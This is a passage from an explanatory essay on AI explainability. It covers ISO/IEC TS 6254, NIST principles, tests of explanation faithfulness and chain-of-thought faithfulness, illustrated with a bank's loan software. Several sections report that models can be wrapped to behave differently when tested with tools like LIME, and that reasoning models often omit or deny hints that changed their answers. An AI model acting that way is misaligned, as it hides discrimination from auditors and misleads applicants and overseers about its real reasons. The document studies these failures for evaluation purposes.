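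Such a rerun is harder for an agent than for a scoring model. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the bank may need several reruns to be confident in the result. An agent's behaviour can also change with what it has stored in memory. ISO/IEC 12792 uses the term *evolutive system* for a system whose behaviour can change without any action by its developer, and one of its examples is a system with a storage component. If the loan agent keeps notes from one applicant to the next, it may treat an identical application differently a week later, even though no software version has changed. The bank would therefore have to save the agent's instructions, memory contents and every tool result as they were at the time of the decision.

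## Whether an explanation is accurate

A bank that keeps these records can rerun a decision and check whether its letter gave the real reason. The applicant can't do this, and a false reason often sounds as plausible as a true one. Official documents differ on whether the reason must be real. TS 6254 accepts explanations that cite reasons the system never used, whereas NIST's report makes accuracy a separate principle.

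### Rationales and justifications

Suppose a 17-year-old applies for a loan. The bank's software first compares the applicant's score with the 0.80 threshold, and it stops at the first check an application fails. The applicant scores 0.41, so the software refuses the loan without reaching the rule that excludes anyone under 18. The scoring model doesn't use age either. The bank then sends a letter saying that it doesn't lend to people under 18. That is true, and it would have been enough for a refusal, but the applicant's age had no effect on this decision.

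ISO/IEC define six linked terms that help to describe this case:

| Term | Meaning in TS 6254 | In this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | Something the decision process considers and that can affect the decision | Missed payments |
| Cause | Any circumstance that can lead to the decision, such as a factor's value or a step in the process | Seven missed payments; the threshold check |
| Rationale | Information on which the system based the decision | The score was too low, mainly because of seven missed payments |
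| Justification | Information sufficient to choose the decision | The applicant is 17 |
| Explanation | A rationale or justification, expressed so that people can understand it | The letter |
| Interpretation | The result of a person understanding a rationale or justification | The applicant's understanding that 17 is too young |

The age rule is only a justification for this refusal, but it is a rationale for the system in general, because ISO/IEC also use "rationale" for causes that can affect past or future decisions.

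It makes some sense to count both as explanations. A reviewer deciding whether the refusal should stand only needs to know that a sufficient reason exists. But the applicant may wait until they turn 18, apply again and be refused again because of the missed payments. TS 6254's definition of an explanation doesn't require the bank to say which kind of reason it is giving. The bank could easily do so by writing "we refused because" for a rationale and "we would also have refused because" for a justification.

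Under these definitions, the bank's letter counts as an explanation even if the bank falsely claims in it that the software applied the age rule, because the letter still expresses a justification.

### Accurate explanations of wrong decisions

Phillips and colleagues at NIST distinguish giving an explanation from giving a correct one. Their first principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons, whatever their quality. Their explanation accuracy principle requires an explanation to reflect the actual reason for an output, or the system's process. The letter about age satisfies the first principle. It describes the bank's process correctly, but it fails the accuracy principle as an explanation of this refusal.

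Explanation accuracy also differs from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement was right. In the case of the misread debt, a letter citing "a debt of €20,000" would have accurately explained a wrong refusal, and a letter can also give a false reason for a correct one.

Phillips and colleagues let the required detail vary with the audience, so an accurate explanation can leave things out. Leue and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which an explanation is "provably correct" information that measurably helps its audience understand. This would stop suppliers from calling a false account an explanation, but it is a hard standard to meet for a neural network. A bank can prove by running the model again that a certain change would have reversed a loan refusal, but it has no comparable proof that the refusal was "mainly" due to missed payments.

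### Counterfactuals or readable models

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's reasoning people need to see. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that someone affected by a decision doesn't need to see any of the internal logic. In its example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. This describes how the decision depends on outside facts. The paper argues that such statements can help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change.

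A counterfactual still has to be true, which the bank can check by running the model with an income of £45,000, but it doesn't have to be complete. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, using data that tend to produce bias against black students. They searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. For black students, this change included becoming white, but for white students it left race alone, so their counterfactuals didn't reveal that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change a protected attribute is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant, and they suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

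*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for models that people can understand without a separate explanation. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so any useful imitation must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. This is a good argument against relying on imitations, but it doesn't apply to partial statements about a model. For example, "With €3,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" can be true without reproducing the model.

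Rudin also argues that an imitation of a model can reproduce its outputs while relying on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so their model could have used race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS did not use it.

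Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, readable models performed as well as black boxes with explanations attached.

A readable model doesn't have to be short. Suppose a bank's model refuses any applicant who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having both a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts. The bank can show an applicant only the condition they met. That condition was sufficient for the refusal and was part of what the model computed, so it is both a justification and a rationale. If the applicant met two conditions, the bank should list both.

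Rudin also objects to counterfactuals for a practical reason. The most useful counterfactual describes the change that is easiest for the applicant, but the bank rarely knows whether the applicant would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job.

Rudin's case is strong for the bank's scoring model, because the model's inputs are a few figures with clear meanings. It is much weaker for the document reader or an agent built on a language model, because no short list of rules could perform their tasks. The bank has to explain those systems after the fact and then test the explanations.

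### How often a surrogate agrees with the system

The simplest test compares decisions. ISO/IEC define behavioural accuracy as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system actually makes. To measure it for a surrogate, such as a small decision tree that imitates the loan software, an analyst does the following:

1. Set aside some applications before fitting the tree.
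2. Run each of them through both the software and the tree.
3. Calculate the share on which the two agree.

If *D* is the software's decision, *g* the tree's, and *n* the number of applications, then

$$\text{behavioural accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i)=D(x_i)\big]$$

Suppose the analyst tests 100 applications, with these results:

| | Tree approves | Tree refuses | Total |
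|---|---|---|---|
| **Software approves** | 79 | 1 | 80 |
| **Software refuses** | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The tree matches 94 of the 100 decisions, so its behavioural accuracy is 94%. But a tree that approved everyone would match 80. Refused applicants are the ones who need an explanation, and the tree matches the decision for only 15 of the 20, or 75%. For the other five, its explanation would lead to approval. Because the sample has only 20 refusals, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, so the bank should test several hundred refusals before it relies on the tree.

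Even 100% agreement can mislead. If people in one district tend to have large debts, the tree might refuse them because of the district while the software refuses them because of the debts. Behavioural accuracy compares only outcomes, so it can't distinguish a rationale from a justification.

Someone could exploit this. Phillips and colleagues describe work by Aivodji and colleagues on "fairwashing", which means presenting readable models that closely approximate a black box but are much fairer than it is. A supplier could use such a model to pass an agreement test and still hide the black box's discrimination.

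### Removing the features that supposedly mattered

Another kind of test checks whether the features an explanation calls important really affect the output. Samek and colleagues, whose work Phillips and colleagues summarise, deleted the most important pixels of an image step by step and measured how much the classification score changed. For a loan, an analyst would:

1. Rank the features by the importance the explanation gives them.
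2. Replace the top feature's value with a neutral one and run the model again.
3. Continue down the list, recording the score each time.

If the explanation is accurate, the score should change quickly at first. The test assumes that the analyst knows what a neutral value is, and that assumption can decide the result. Take the logistic regression that gave an applicant 0.74, with five missed payments, six years of credit history and €12,000 of debt. The table shows how much the weighted sum *z* changes when the analyst replaces one feature with the average applicant's value or with zero:

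| Feature replaced | With the average | With zero |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.72 | +0.90 |
| Debt | +0.36 | +1.44 |
| Credit history | +0.36 | −0.54 |

For the same model and applicant, an explanation that puts missed payments first does best with averages, but one that puts debt first does best with zeros.

The same happens with images. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 explanation methods by this test on over 2,000 images, and the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that the best method depends on the replacement even for linear models. Replacing values with zero favours methods such as Integrated Gradients, while adding random noise favours plain gradients.

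The replacement for removed pixels should erase information but leave a realistic image, and none of the usual replacements that Picard and colleagues tried did both. A reverse test, which starts with an empty image and restores the most important pixels first, gave more stable rankings, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike those the model was trained to recognise. Picard and colleagues designed a replacement that better balances erasing information with keeping the image realistic.

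Unrealistic inputs also make cheating possible. Phillips and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues wrapped a classifier in software that behaves normally on real data but gives different outputs on the slightly altered copies that tools such as LIME create. Such a system could discriminate against real applicants but appear fair when someone tests it with one of these tools.

One way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to remove the features from the training data as well, retrain the model, and see how far its accuracy falls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, called Remove and Retrain, and repeated the training five times for each setting to allow for chance. It acknowledges that the test can miss redundant features. If salary and monthly deposits carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls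 of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test favours blurry explanations. For a refused applicant, the test's more basic drawback is that the retrained model isn't the one that refused the loan.

For medical images, researchers sometimes check instead whether an explanation highlights the tumour. This shows where the explanation points, but Akter et al. (2026) argue in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that it doesn't by itself show that the model relies on the tumour. The model may not use the region a doctor would look at. Akter et al. treat removal tests as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, which seems about right.

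### Randomising the model and changing the input slightly

An explanation of what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network could only guess at new images, so its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

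Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp, another popular method, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model.

The problem was hard to spot by looking at the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original. Similarly, a bank's program for writing refusal letters might always list debt first because most refused applicants have debts. The letters would look plausible but would stay the same if someone scrambled the scoring model.

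Passing this test proves only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. Random noise would also pass, because it changes every time.

Stability tests would catch the random noise. An analyst changes the input slightly and checks that the explanation changes only slightly too. For example, Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola added white noise to the inputs and measured how much the explanations changed. The test relies on the model itself treating similar inputs alike. If the bank's model penalises a fifth missed payment far more heavily than the fourth, an accurate explanation should change sharply between the two. The program that always lists debt first would also get a perfect score for stability, because its explanation never changes.

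Some tests are too easy to be useful. One checks whether the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that SHAP and other methods with this property built in pass automatically.

### What the explanation claims

Tests can also disagree because they check different claims. Suppose an applicant has missed payments, high debt and an irregular income, and the model estimates their risk of default at 0.90. In this invented model, debt and irregular income matter much more together than separately. An analyst replaces some of these features with ordinary values and gets the following risks:

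| Features left unchanged | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 |
| Missed payments | 0.60 |
| Irregular income | 0.30 |
| Debt and irregular income | 0.80 |
| Missed payments and debt | 0.60 |

The bank is choosing between a letter that blames missed payments and one that blames irregular income. Two common measures can compare them. If *s* is the risk, *R* the features a letter names, $x^{R}$ the application with only those features left unchanged, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the application with only those features replaced, then

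$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the named features alone produce nearly the same risk as all the features together. The letter about missed payments does better on this measure, scoring 0.30 against 0.60 for the letter about irregular income. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the risk falls a lot when the named features are removed. The letter about irregular income does better here, with 0.30 against 0.10 for missed payments.

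Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also disagree with a third, *infidelity*. Infidelity compares the change in score that an attribution $\phi$ predicts with the actual change, averaged over many alterations *I* of the input:

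$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

They argue that the disagreement arises because "accurate" doesn't specify what an explanation means and each test assumes a different meaning, not because of measurement error. "Missed payments" could mean that the missed payments would have been enough for a high risk, which is close to a justification in ISO/IEC's sense. It could also mean that the risk would have been lower without them, which is close to a counterfactual. The bank should decide which meaning it intends in its letters before it chooses a test.

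Shanklin and colleagues apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. The procedure takes the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference customer, divides it among groups of related features using Shapley values, and names the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice that does best on one faithfulness test. The setting supports some of the choices in that test but leaves others open. The chosen notice names the factors that account for most of the gap, but fixing those factors might still not get the applicant a loan.

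### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write reasons for their own decisions, which raises the same question of accuracy. The table of contents of TS 6254 lists "rationale-based processing" separately from "rationale generation as auxiliary output". These headings seem to distinguish reasons the system uses to reach its decision from reasons it produces alongside the decision.

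Suppose the bank has a language model extract the grounds for refusal from an application, and a second program decides using only those grounds. The written grounds then determine the decision. If one model instead outputs "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons, those reasons may not have influenced the decision.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes *Faithful CoT*, a method that works in the first way. A language model translates a question into a program, for example in Python, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. Anyone can check that the answer follows from the program, but this doesn't explain why the model wrote that particular program.

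Most current systems fall in between. They write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer. The steps can affect the answer because the model continues from its own text. But the model can still draw on everything else in its instructions and the application, so the steps may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is accurate by using hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

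Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also cites misleading cases, in which a reasoning model's output contained the sentence "I don't see any hints in this question" although the hint had changed the answer.

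Chua and Evans found more encouraging results in another 2025 experiment. DeepSeek R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* notes that this work tested only hints that invite the model to agree with someone's opinion.

The gap between 39% and 59% for the same model shows how much the results depend on the set-up. They also depend on the method of judging whether a chain of thought mentions a hint, which is the subject of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). All these figures come from models of early 2025, so they are poor estimates for current models.

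Whether written reasoning is faithful also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model can follow the hint "the answer is D" without mentioning it, but it may have to write out a long calculation to get it right. For the bank, this means that an agent's reasoning is probably good evidence of how it added up debts from twelve bank statements, but weaker evidence that the applicant's district played no part, because an agent can be biased by district without working through any steps.

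A 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, described in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that models often keep generating a chain of thought long after they have settled on an answer. The researchers call this later reasoning "performative". It may contain nothing false, but it can't have led to the answer.

Researchers can look for such reasoning by changing the text. According to *Lie to Me*, one study of Claude models cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or paraphrased it, to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, the model probably didn't need it. An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used its reasoning or may have corrected the mistake.

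*Position* (2026) describes a test that suits the bank better. Suppose an agent refuses an application and gives a debt of €12,000 as the decisive reason. The bank then gives it the same application with the debt changed to €2,000. If the agent still refuses, the debt wasn't decisive and the stated reason was inaccurate. The paper also proposes training models to pass such tests, which could make their stated reasons more reliable.

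The reasoning and the final answer can differ too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The bank's agent, for example, might mention the applicant's district in its reasoning but leave it out of the letter. The letter would then be inaccurate even though the reasoning was accurate, and only someone with access to the log could tell.

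### People's accounts of their own decisions

People's explanations of their own judgements are also largely unreliable, according to a research review by Phillips and colleagues. People invent reasons for their decisions, even for personal opinions. In studies of "choice blindness", participants misremembered what they had chosen and gave reasons for choices they had never made. People are also inaccurate about which facial features they use to recognise someone. Some evidence suggests that they decide first and find reasons afterwards. As with software, inaccurate explanations are weak evidence of bad decisions, since people can be very good at a task without being able to say how they do it.

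Asking for reasons can make decisions worse. Phillips and colleagues cite research on lie detection, in which people do badly when asked to judge explicitly whether someone is lying, but can do better when researchers infer their judgement from an indirect task. A bank that makes its reviewers write down their reasons may therefore change their decisions.

Phillips and colleagues offer human performance as a baseline without settling whether machines should have to do better. It is a fair baseline for judging whether replacing the software with a person would give applicants more accurate reasons, which it often might not. But much of the evidence on human explanations concerns quick judgements, such as recognising a face, and a reviewer who works through a file using written criteria may explain their decision more accurately.

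The baseline is a less fair standard for what the bank should accept from software. The bank can rerun its scoring model on a file thousands of times, changing one figure each time, but nobody can make a reviewer forget a file and judge it again. A flaw in the software's explanations can also affect every applicant, whereas a reviewer's invented reasons affect only the files that reviewer handles. People also invent reasons, but that is a weak excuse for not using better explanations of the software if they are available.

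The bank can still test its reviewers as a group. It could give two similar groups of reviewers the same files, except that the applicants live in a different district in each version. If one version gets more refusals and no reviewer mentions the district in their written reasons, the reviewers have failed the same test as the language models that didn't mention their hints.

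## How developers choose and build explanations

A bank's developers have to decide which kind of explanation to build before they can test it. More than half of ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers this choice. Clause 7 covers the system's life cycle, clause 8 classifies explanation needs and methods, and clause 9 catalogues methods. Together they imply a procedure in which developers describe what the audience needs, choose a form, choose a technical approach, and check the practical constraints. The content of some steps is inferred from the public headings.

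### Describing the need

ISO/IEC list seven properties of an explanation need:

- **Expertise:** what the audience already knows. A loan officer may know a lot about credit and nothing about neural networks.
- **Activity:** what the person is doing when they need the explanation, such as fixing a model or preparing an appeal.
- **Scope:** presumably whether the explanation covers one decision, a group of decisions or the whole model.
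- **Completeness:** how many of the causes it includes.
- **Depth:** how far it follows each cause. A list of all 17 factors behind a score, with no further detail, is complete but shallow.
- **Reasoning path:** probably the route between input and decision. An explanation can run forwards through the software's steps, or backwards from the refusal to what would have prevented it.
- **Implicit or explicit:** whether the explanation states the reasons or lets people work them out, as a risk analyst can from a points table.

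It is safer for developers to ask people about these properties than to guess them. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared ways of asking employees of a German IT consulting company what they wanted explained about their personnel software. Interviews produced the most distinct needs for the time spent. A survey with 188 usable responses produced the most needs overall, but many were duplicates. In the interviews and focus groups, participants who answered freely before seeing a list of types of explanation need named more needs, and more varied ones, than those who saw the list from the start.

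This suggests that a bank should ask applicants open questions before going through the seven properties. But part of the gain may come from asking twice. Interviews that introduced the list later took 16 minutes on average, compared with 12 minutes for those that started with it.

People also tend to say yes when asked whether they want an explanation, because they don't think of any downside. Klünder cites earlier work showing that explanations can make software harder to use and add to people's mental load. The bank will therefore learn more by asking applicants what they would do with an explanation than whether they would like one.

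The developers then have to turn the need into a requirement. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) propose ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement. For example, it should be unambiguous, verifiable, and about only one thing. "The system shall give refused applicants a clear explanation" is not verifiable because nobody can test "clear". A better version is "When the software refuses an application, the letter states one change to the applicant's figures that would have led to approval." The bank can check this by resubmitting the application with the change. A separate requirement, with its own test, covers whether applicants understand the letter.

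The 20 practitioners Obaidi and colleagues surveyed considered correctness very important, but the researchers left it off their list because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what people need. The researchers also allow for requirements that change the system so that people no longer need an explanation. In the case of the misread payslip, the software could have helped the applicant more than any letter by showing them the income it had read and asking them to confirm it.

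### Choosing a form

The six forms of explanation in TS 6254 are numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based and interactive. A SHAP value is numeric, a partial dependence plot is visual, a refusal letter is textual, and a decision tree is structured. An example-based explanation might show an applicant three similar past cases and their outcomes, and an interactive one might let the applicant enter a different debt amount and see the new score.

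Form and method are largely separate choices. The bank can present the same SHAP values as numbers, a bar chart or a sentence. The method behind a textual explanation is especially hard to identify, because the bank might have filled a template with SHAP values or asked a language model to explain the refusal. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025) classifies a common type of language-model explanation as post hoc, local and model-agnostic, meaning it doesn't rely on a model's internal structure. LIME belongs in the same three categories.

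### Four technical approaches

ISO/IEC divide explanation methods into four families. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) provide examples of several in *Output Type Before Quality*, a study of an AI model that plans a self-driving car's path from camera images and gives short written reasons. They altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness, and measured how far the planned path moved.

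**Empirical analysis** means studying how a system behaves on carefully chosen data. ISO/IEC's headings include error analysis, fine-grained evaluation, datasets designed for analysis, and ablation. Priyadershi and colleagues compared paths for the original and altered clips and found that all seven alterations had an effect. The bank's developers might find that the scoring model misjudges 6% of all borrowers but 19% of self-employed ones. They would then know where the errors are concentrated, but not how the model produces them.

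**Post hoc interpretation** includes SHAP, LIME and similar methods. Priyadershi and colleagues used SHAP on a second model, which predicted how far the path would move. In one case, a change in brightness moved the path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness only eighth among the features. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because SHAP can't identify a cause that the model it explains has barely learned, and the second model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in its test data.

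**Inherently interpretable components** are parts of a system that people can read directly. ISO/IEC divide them into legible models, meaningful models and models with explicit knowledge. Phillips and colleagues at NIST mention decision trees, regression models and models based on prototypes, which are representative examples of each class. A prototype-based model might refuse a loan applicant because their file closely resembles that of a typical defaulter. The word "components" is useful because a bank can combine a readable scoring model with a document reader whose workings nobody can interpret.

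**Architecture- and task-driven methods** make the explanation part of how the system works. One method splits a task into steps. For example, the bank's document reader outputs an income figure, which a person can check before the scoring model uses it. Another method has the model output more than its decision. The driving model outputs an action, a target and a reason along with each path. However, in the quarter of altered clips where the path moved furthest, all three statements stayed the same in 52% of cases.

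### Checking the constraints

A method that fits the need may still be impractical for technical reasons. ISO/IEC list three constraints: how general the method is, how much access to the model it requires, and how its explanations have to be displayed.

Generality matters because some methods work only with certain kinds of model. Priyadershi and colleagues couldn't use GradCAM because it didn't suit the driving model's architecture. Access matters most when the bank rents its scoring model from a credit bureau. Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients, which the bureau may not share. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, but it could still be too expensive. If the bureau charges €0.05 per score and LIME uses 5,000 altered copies of the application, one explanation costs €250.

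Display limits can rule out an explanation method late in the process. A paper letter can't contain an interactive chart, and a reviewer's screen may have room for only three factors. The developers then have to return to an earlier step and choose another form, or give the explanation somewhere else.

### What explanations can give away

Explanations also create risks, including the exposure of proprietary details. Phillips and colleagues ask how many explanations that would take. For a simple model, the answer is very few. Suppose the bank has a web page that gives exact scores from the earlier logistic regression, which uses missed payments *m*, years of credit history *h* and debt *d*. Each score *p* provides one equation:

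$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 m + b_2 h + b_3 d$$

The model has four unknowns, so a competitor who knows its form can calculate them all from four suitable applications. If the page shows only "approved" or "refused", they need more queries, but not many more. For example, they might want to find the highest debt, between €0 and €50,000, at which a certain applicant would get the loan. If more debt never helps, they can halve the range with each query and find the answer to within €100 in nine queries.

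Explanations can also expose weaknesses in the system. An applicant who learns that €3,000 less debt would have been enough could borrow the money from a relative, repay the debt and apply again. The software would now approve them, although they owe as much as before. Example-based explanations raise a privacy problem, because the examples may be real customers. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 has a heading on security and privacy in its annex on concerns, but gives no details under it.

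Phillips and colleagues note that the right precautions depend on whether the audience is inside or outside the organisation. The bank can show its own developers exact figures and, for outsiders, round the scores on its web page and limit the number of queries. But rounding makes the explanation worse. If paying off some debt would raise an applicant's score from 0.66 to 0.74, and the page rounds to one decimal place, the applicant will see 0.7 both times and conclude that paying it off is pointless.

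People may ignore an explanation that means nothing to them, and an inaccurate one can lead them to a wrong decision. Phillips and colleagues give the example of an examiner who compares faces using software that indicates which parts of the face are useful. If it indicates the wrong parts, the examiner may wrongly match two people.

### One system, three audiences

The table applies the procedure to the bank's loan software. The developer wants to know why the scoring model misjudges self-employed people, the applicant wants to reapply, and the auditor wants to know whether the bank's records support its letters.

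| Step | Developer | Applicant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Machine learning and credit data | None assumed | Auditing, some statistics |
| Activity | Fixing the model | Reapplying | Checking a sample of refusals |
| Scope | Decisions about self-employed people | One refusal by the whole system | Each refusal in the sample |
| Completeness | All large sources of error | One or two changes that would be enough | Every step that could have caused the refusal |
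| Depth | Down to features and training data | Figures the applicant can recognise | The recorded value at each step |
| Reasoning path | Backwards from errors | Backwards from an approval | Forwards from application to letter |
| Implicit or explicit | Implicit | Explicit | Explicit, with evidence |
| Form | Numeric and visual | Textual | Structured |
| Approach | Empirical analysis | Post hoc interpretation | Architecture-driven (separate, recorded steps) |
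| Main constraint | Needs to know who repaid | Must fit in a letter | Needs logs and old model versions |
| **Chosen method** | Error analysis by type of income, then ablation | Counterfactual for the whole system, with the figures it used | Replay of each recorded decision, step by step |
| **Test** | Does the resulting fix reduce errors on new self-employed borrowers? | Does the stated change lead to approval, and do readers know what to do? | Can the auditor find errors that the bank has planted in test files? |

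The bank has repayment data only for people it lent to, so an error analysis can't show how many refused self-employed applicants would have repaid. If the bank is willing to risk the money, the developer could partly solve this by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold and tracking whether they repay.

SHAP is very popular, but it isn't in the table because none of these people asked how to divide a score among its features. An applicant who wanted to appeal might need something closer to that. The seven properties narrow the choice of method but don't determine it, so a different developer could reasonably start with SHAP to look for suspicious features.

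### Two roles over the life cycle

ISO/IEC describe explainability as a component of the product or an aid to the people who make it. A program that writes refusal letters, for example, would be a component. TS 6254 has separate headings for the two roles at three stages of the life cycle.

| Stage | Explainability as a component | Explainability as an aid |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Write the program that produces the letters | Find out why the model misjudges self-employed people |
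| Verification and validation | Test whether the letters are accurate and understandable | Check that the model doesn't rely on applicants' districts |
| Deployment | Connect the program to the live software | Show reviewers which kinds of case the model gets wrong |

The roles need separate checks because even excellent tools for debugging the scoring model don't make the letters accurate. Developers can stop using a debugging tool after launch, but someone has to maintain the letter program for as long as the bank refuses loans.

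The life cycle starts with inception, when the bank should identify its audiences. If the bank discovers only after launch that applicants need to know where each figure came from, and the document reader never stored that information, it will have to change both the reader and the letter. The last stage is retirement, when the bank should keep the old model and its records for as long as people can still challenge its decisions.

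Operation and monitoring, continuous validation, and re-evaluation take place between deployment and retirement. Judging by the page numbers in the table of contents, these stages together get less space than the evaluation of the explainability component before launch, even though updates during these stages can make a sound explanation false.

If the bank raises its approval threshold from 0.80 to 0.82, the SHAP values stay the same because the scoring model hasn't changed. But an applicant with a score of 0.74, whose letter said that repaying €3,000 of debt would have been enough, would now reach only 0.80 by doing so, and the software would refuse them again. They would have needed to repay almost €4,000. The program that writes the letters has to use the new threshold, and old letters should have said how long their advice was valid.

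The bank should therefore check its explanations again after any of these events:

- a change to a model, a threshold, a policy rule or the way the software prepares data
- a change to the explanation software, including the reference data with which it compares applicants
- an update to a language model that writes or rephrases the letters
- a change in who applies, for example because the bank starts lending to students
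- a rise in complaints, or in the number of refusals that reviewers overturn

The check is worth doing even when accuracy is stable, because a retrained model can make the same predictions for different reasons. Developers can keep a few hundred past applications and produce their letters again after each change. If only the threshold has changed, any letter that now names different missed payments points to a bug. It is also suspicious if every letter stays the same after the bank replaces the scoring model.

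### Two other frameworks

IEEE (2024) describes its guide, 2894, as an "architectural framework" for explainable AI and a blueprint for building, deploying and managing models. It seems to differ from ISO/IEC TS 6254 mainly in its starting point. IEEE matches types of method to the scenarios in which each applies, while ISO/IEC start with the needs of different people. Scenarios are probably quicker to use, but one as broad as "lending" doesn't distinguish the developer's needs from the applicant's.

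Leue and colleagues list requirements instead of offering a catalogue. An explainable system must be able to produce explanations, and a typical member of the audience must be able to understand both their presentation and their content. The explanations must also be correct and measurably helpful, as in their stricter definition, and the system should be able to adjust their scope and timing. Timing is a useful addition because an explanation can come before a decision. The bank could tell recent arrivals about its 12-month residence rule before they apply, so that they don't apply and get refused.

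The last requirement is that developers should be able to model the system, its context, its audience and the explanation itself. Leue and colleagues want correct explanations to follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, but they concede that any model of the context is a simplification. They checked their list of requirements against two invented scenarios involving a traffic management system, which is a weak test, and they don't claim that the list is complete. They don't say how large a "measurable" improvement has to be.

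### How practitioners choose

Little evidence suggests that developers choose explanation methods by working through a taxonomy. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for *Position*, a 2026 paper on the foundations of explainability research. Respondents most often said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (53%) or because it was popular (47%). Only 29% mentioned rigorous research. The most common type of method was feature attribution, for which respondents used 16 different techniques.

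Of the respondents, 44% also didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share found it hard to explain the results to end users. Only 12% had run user studies. Even so, 76% said the methods had helped them at least moderately. The sample is small and probably overrepresents people who like these methods. The survey also predates any wide use of TS 6254, so it can't show whether that document helps.

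*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on industry practice, is somewhat more encouraging. It reports that practitioners have increasingly adopted explanation toolkits since 2023, and that they now customise SHAP and LIME to show the features and outputs that matter most to their audience. This is an informal way of describing the need, but they do it after choosing the method. There is still little direct evidence. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study of experts in industry and academia, describes itself as the first qualitative study of how people use explanation methods for language software in practice.

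If developers choose explanation methods largely because they are easy to implement, a taxonomy may have more influence when it is built into software than when it is published in a document that developers have to buy. A toolkit could have developers specify who the explanation is for and why those people need it before offering a method.

### The right kind of explanation can still be bad

A more basic criticism of catalogues is that they list methods without indicating which are good enough, and the research they draw on often doesn't settle this either. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers keep inventing methods before anyone has settled what explanations should achieve. They had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined a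 goal for explanations, and only 11% included a user study.

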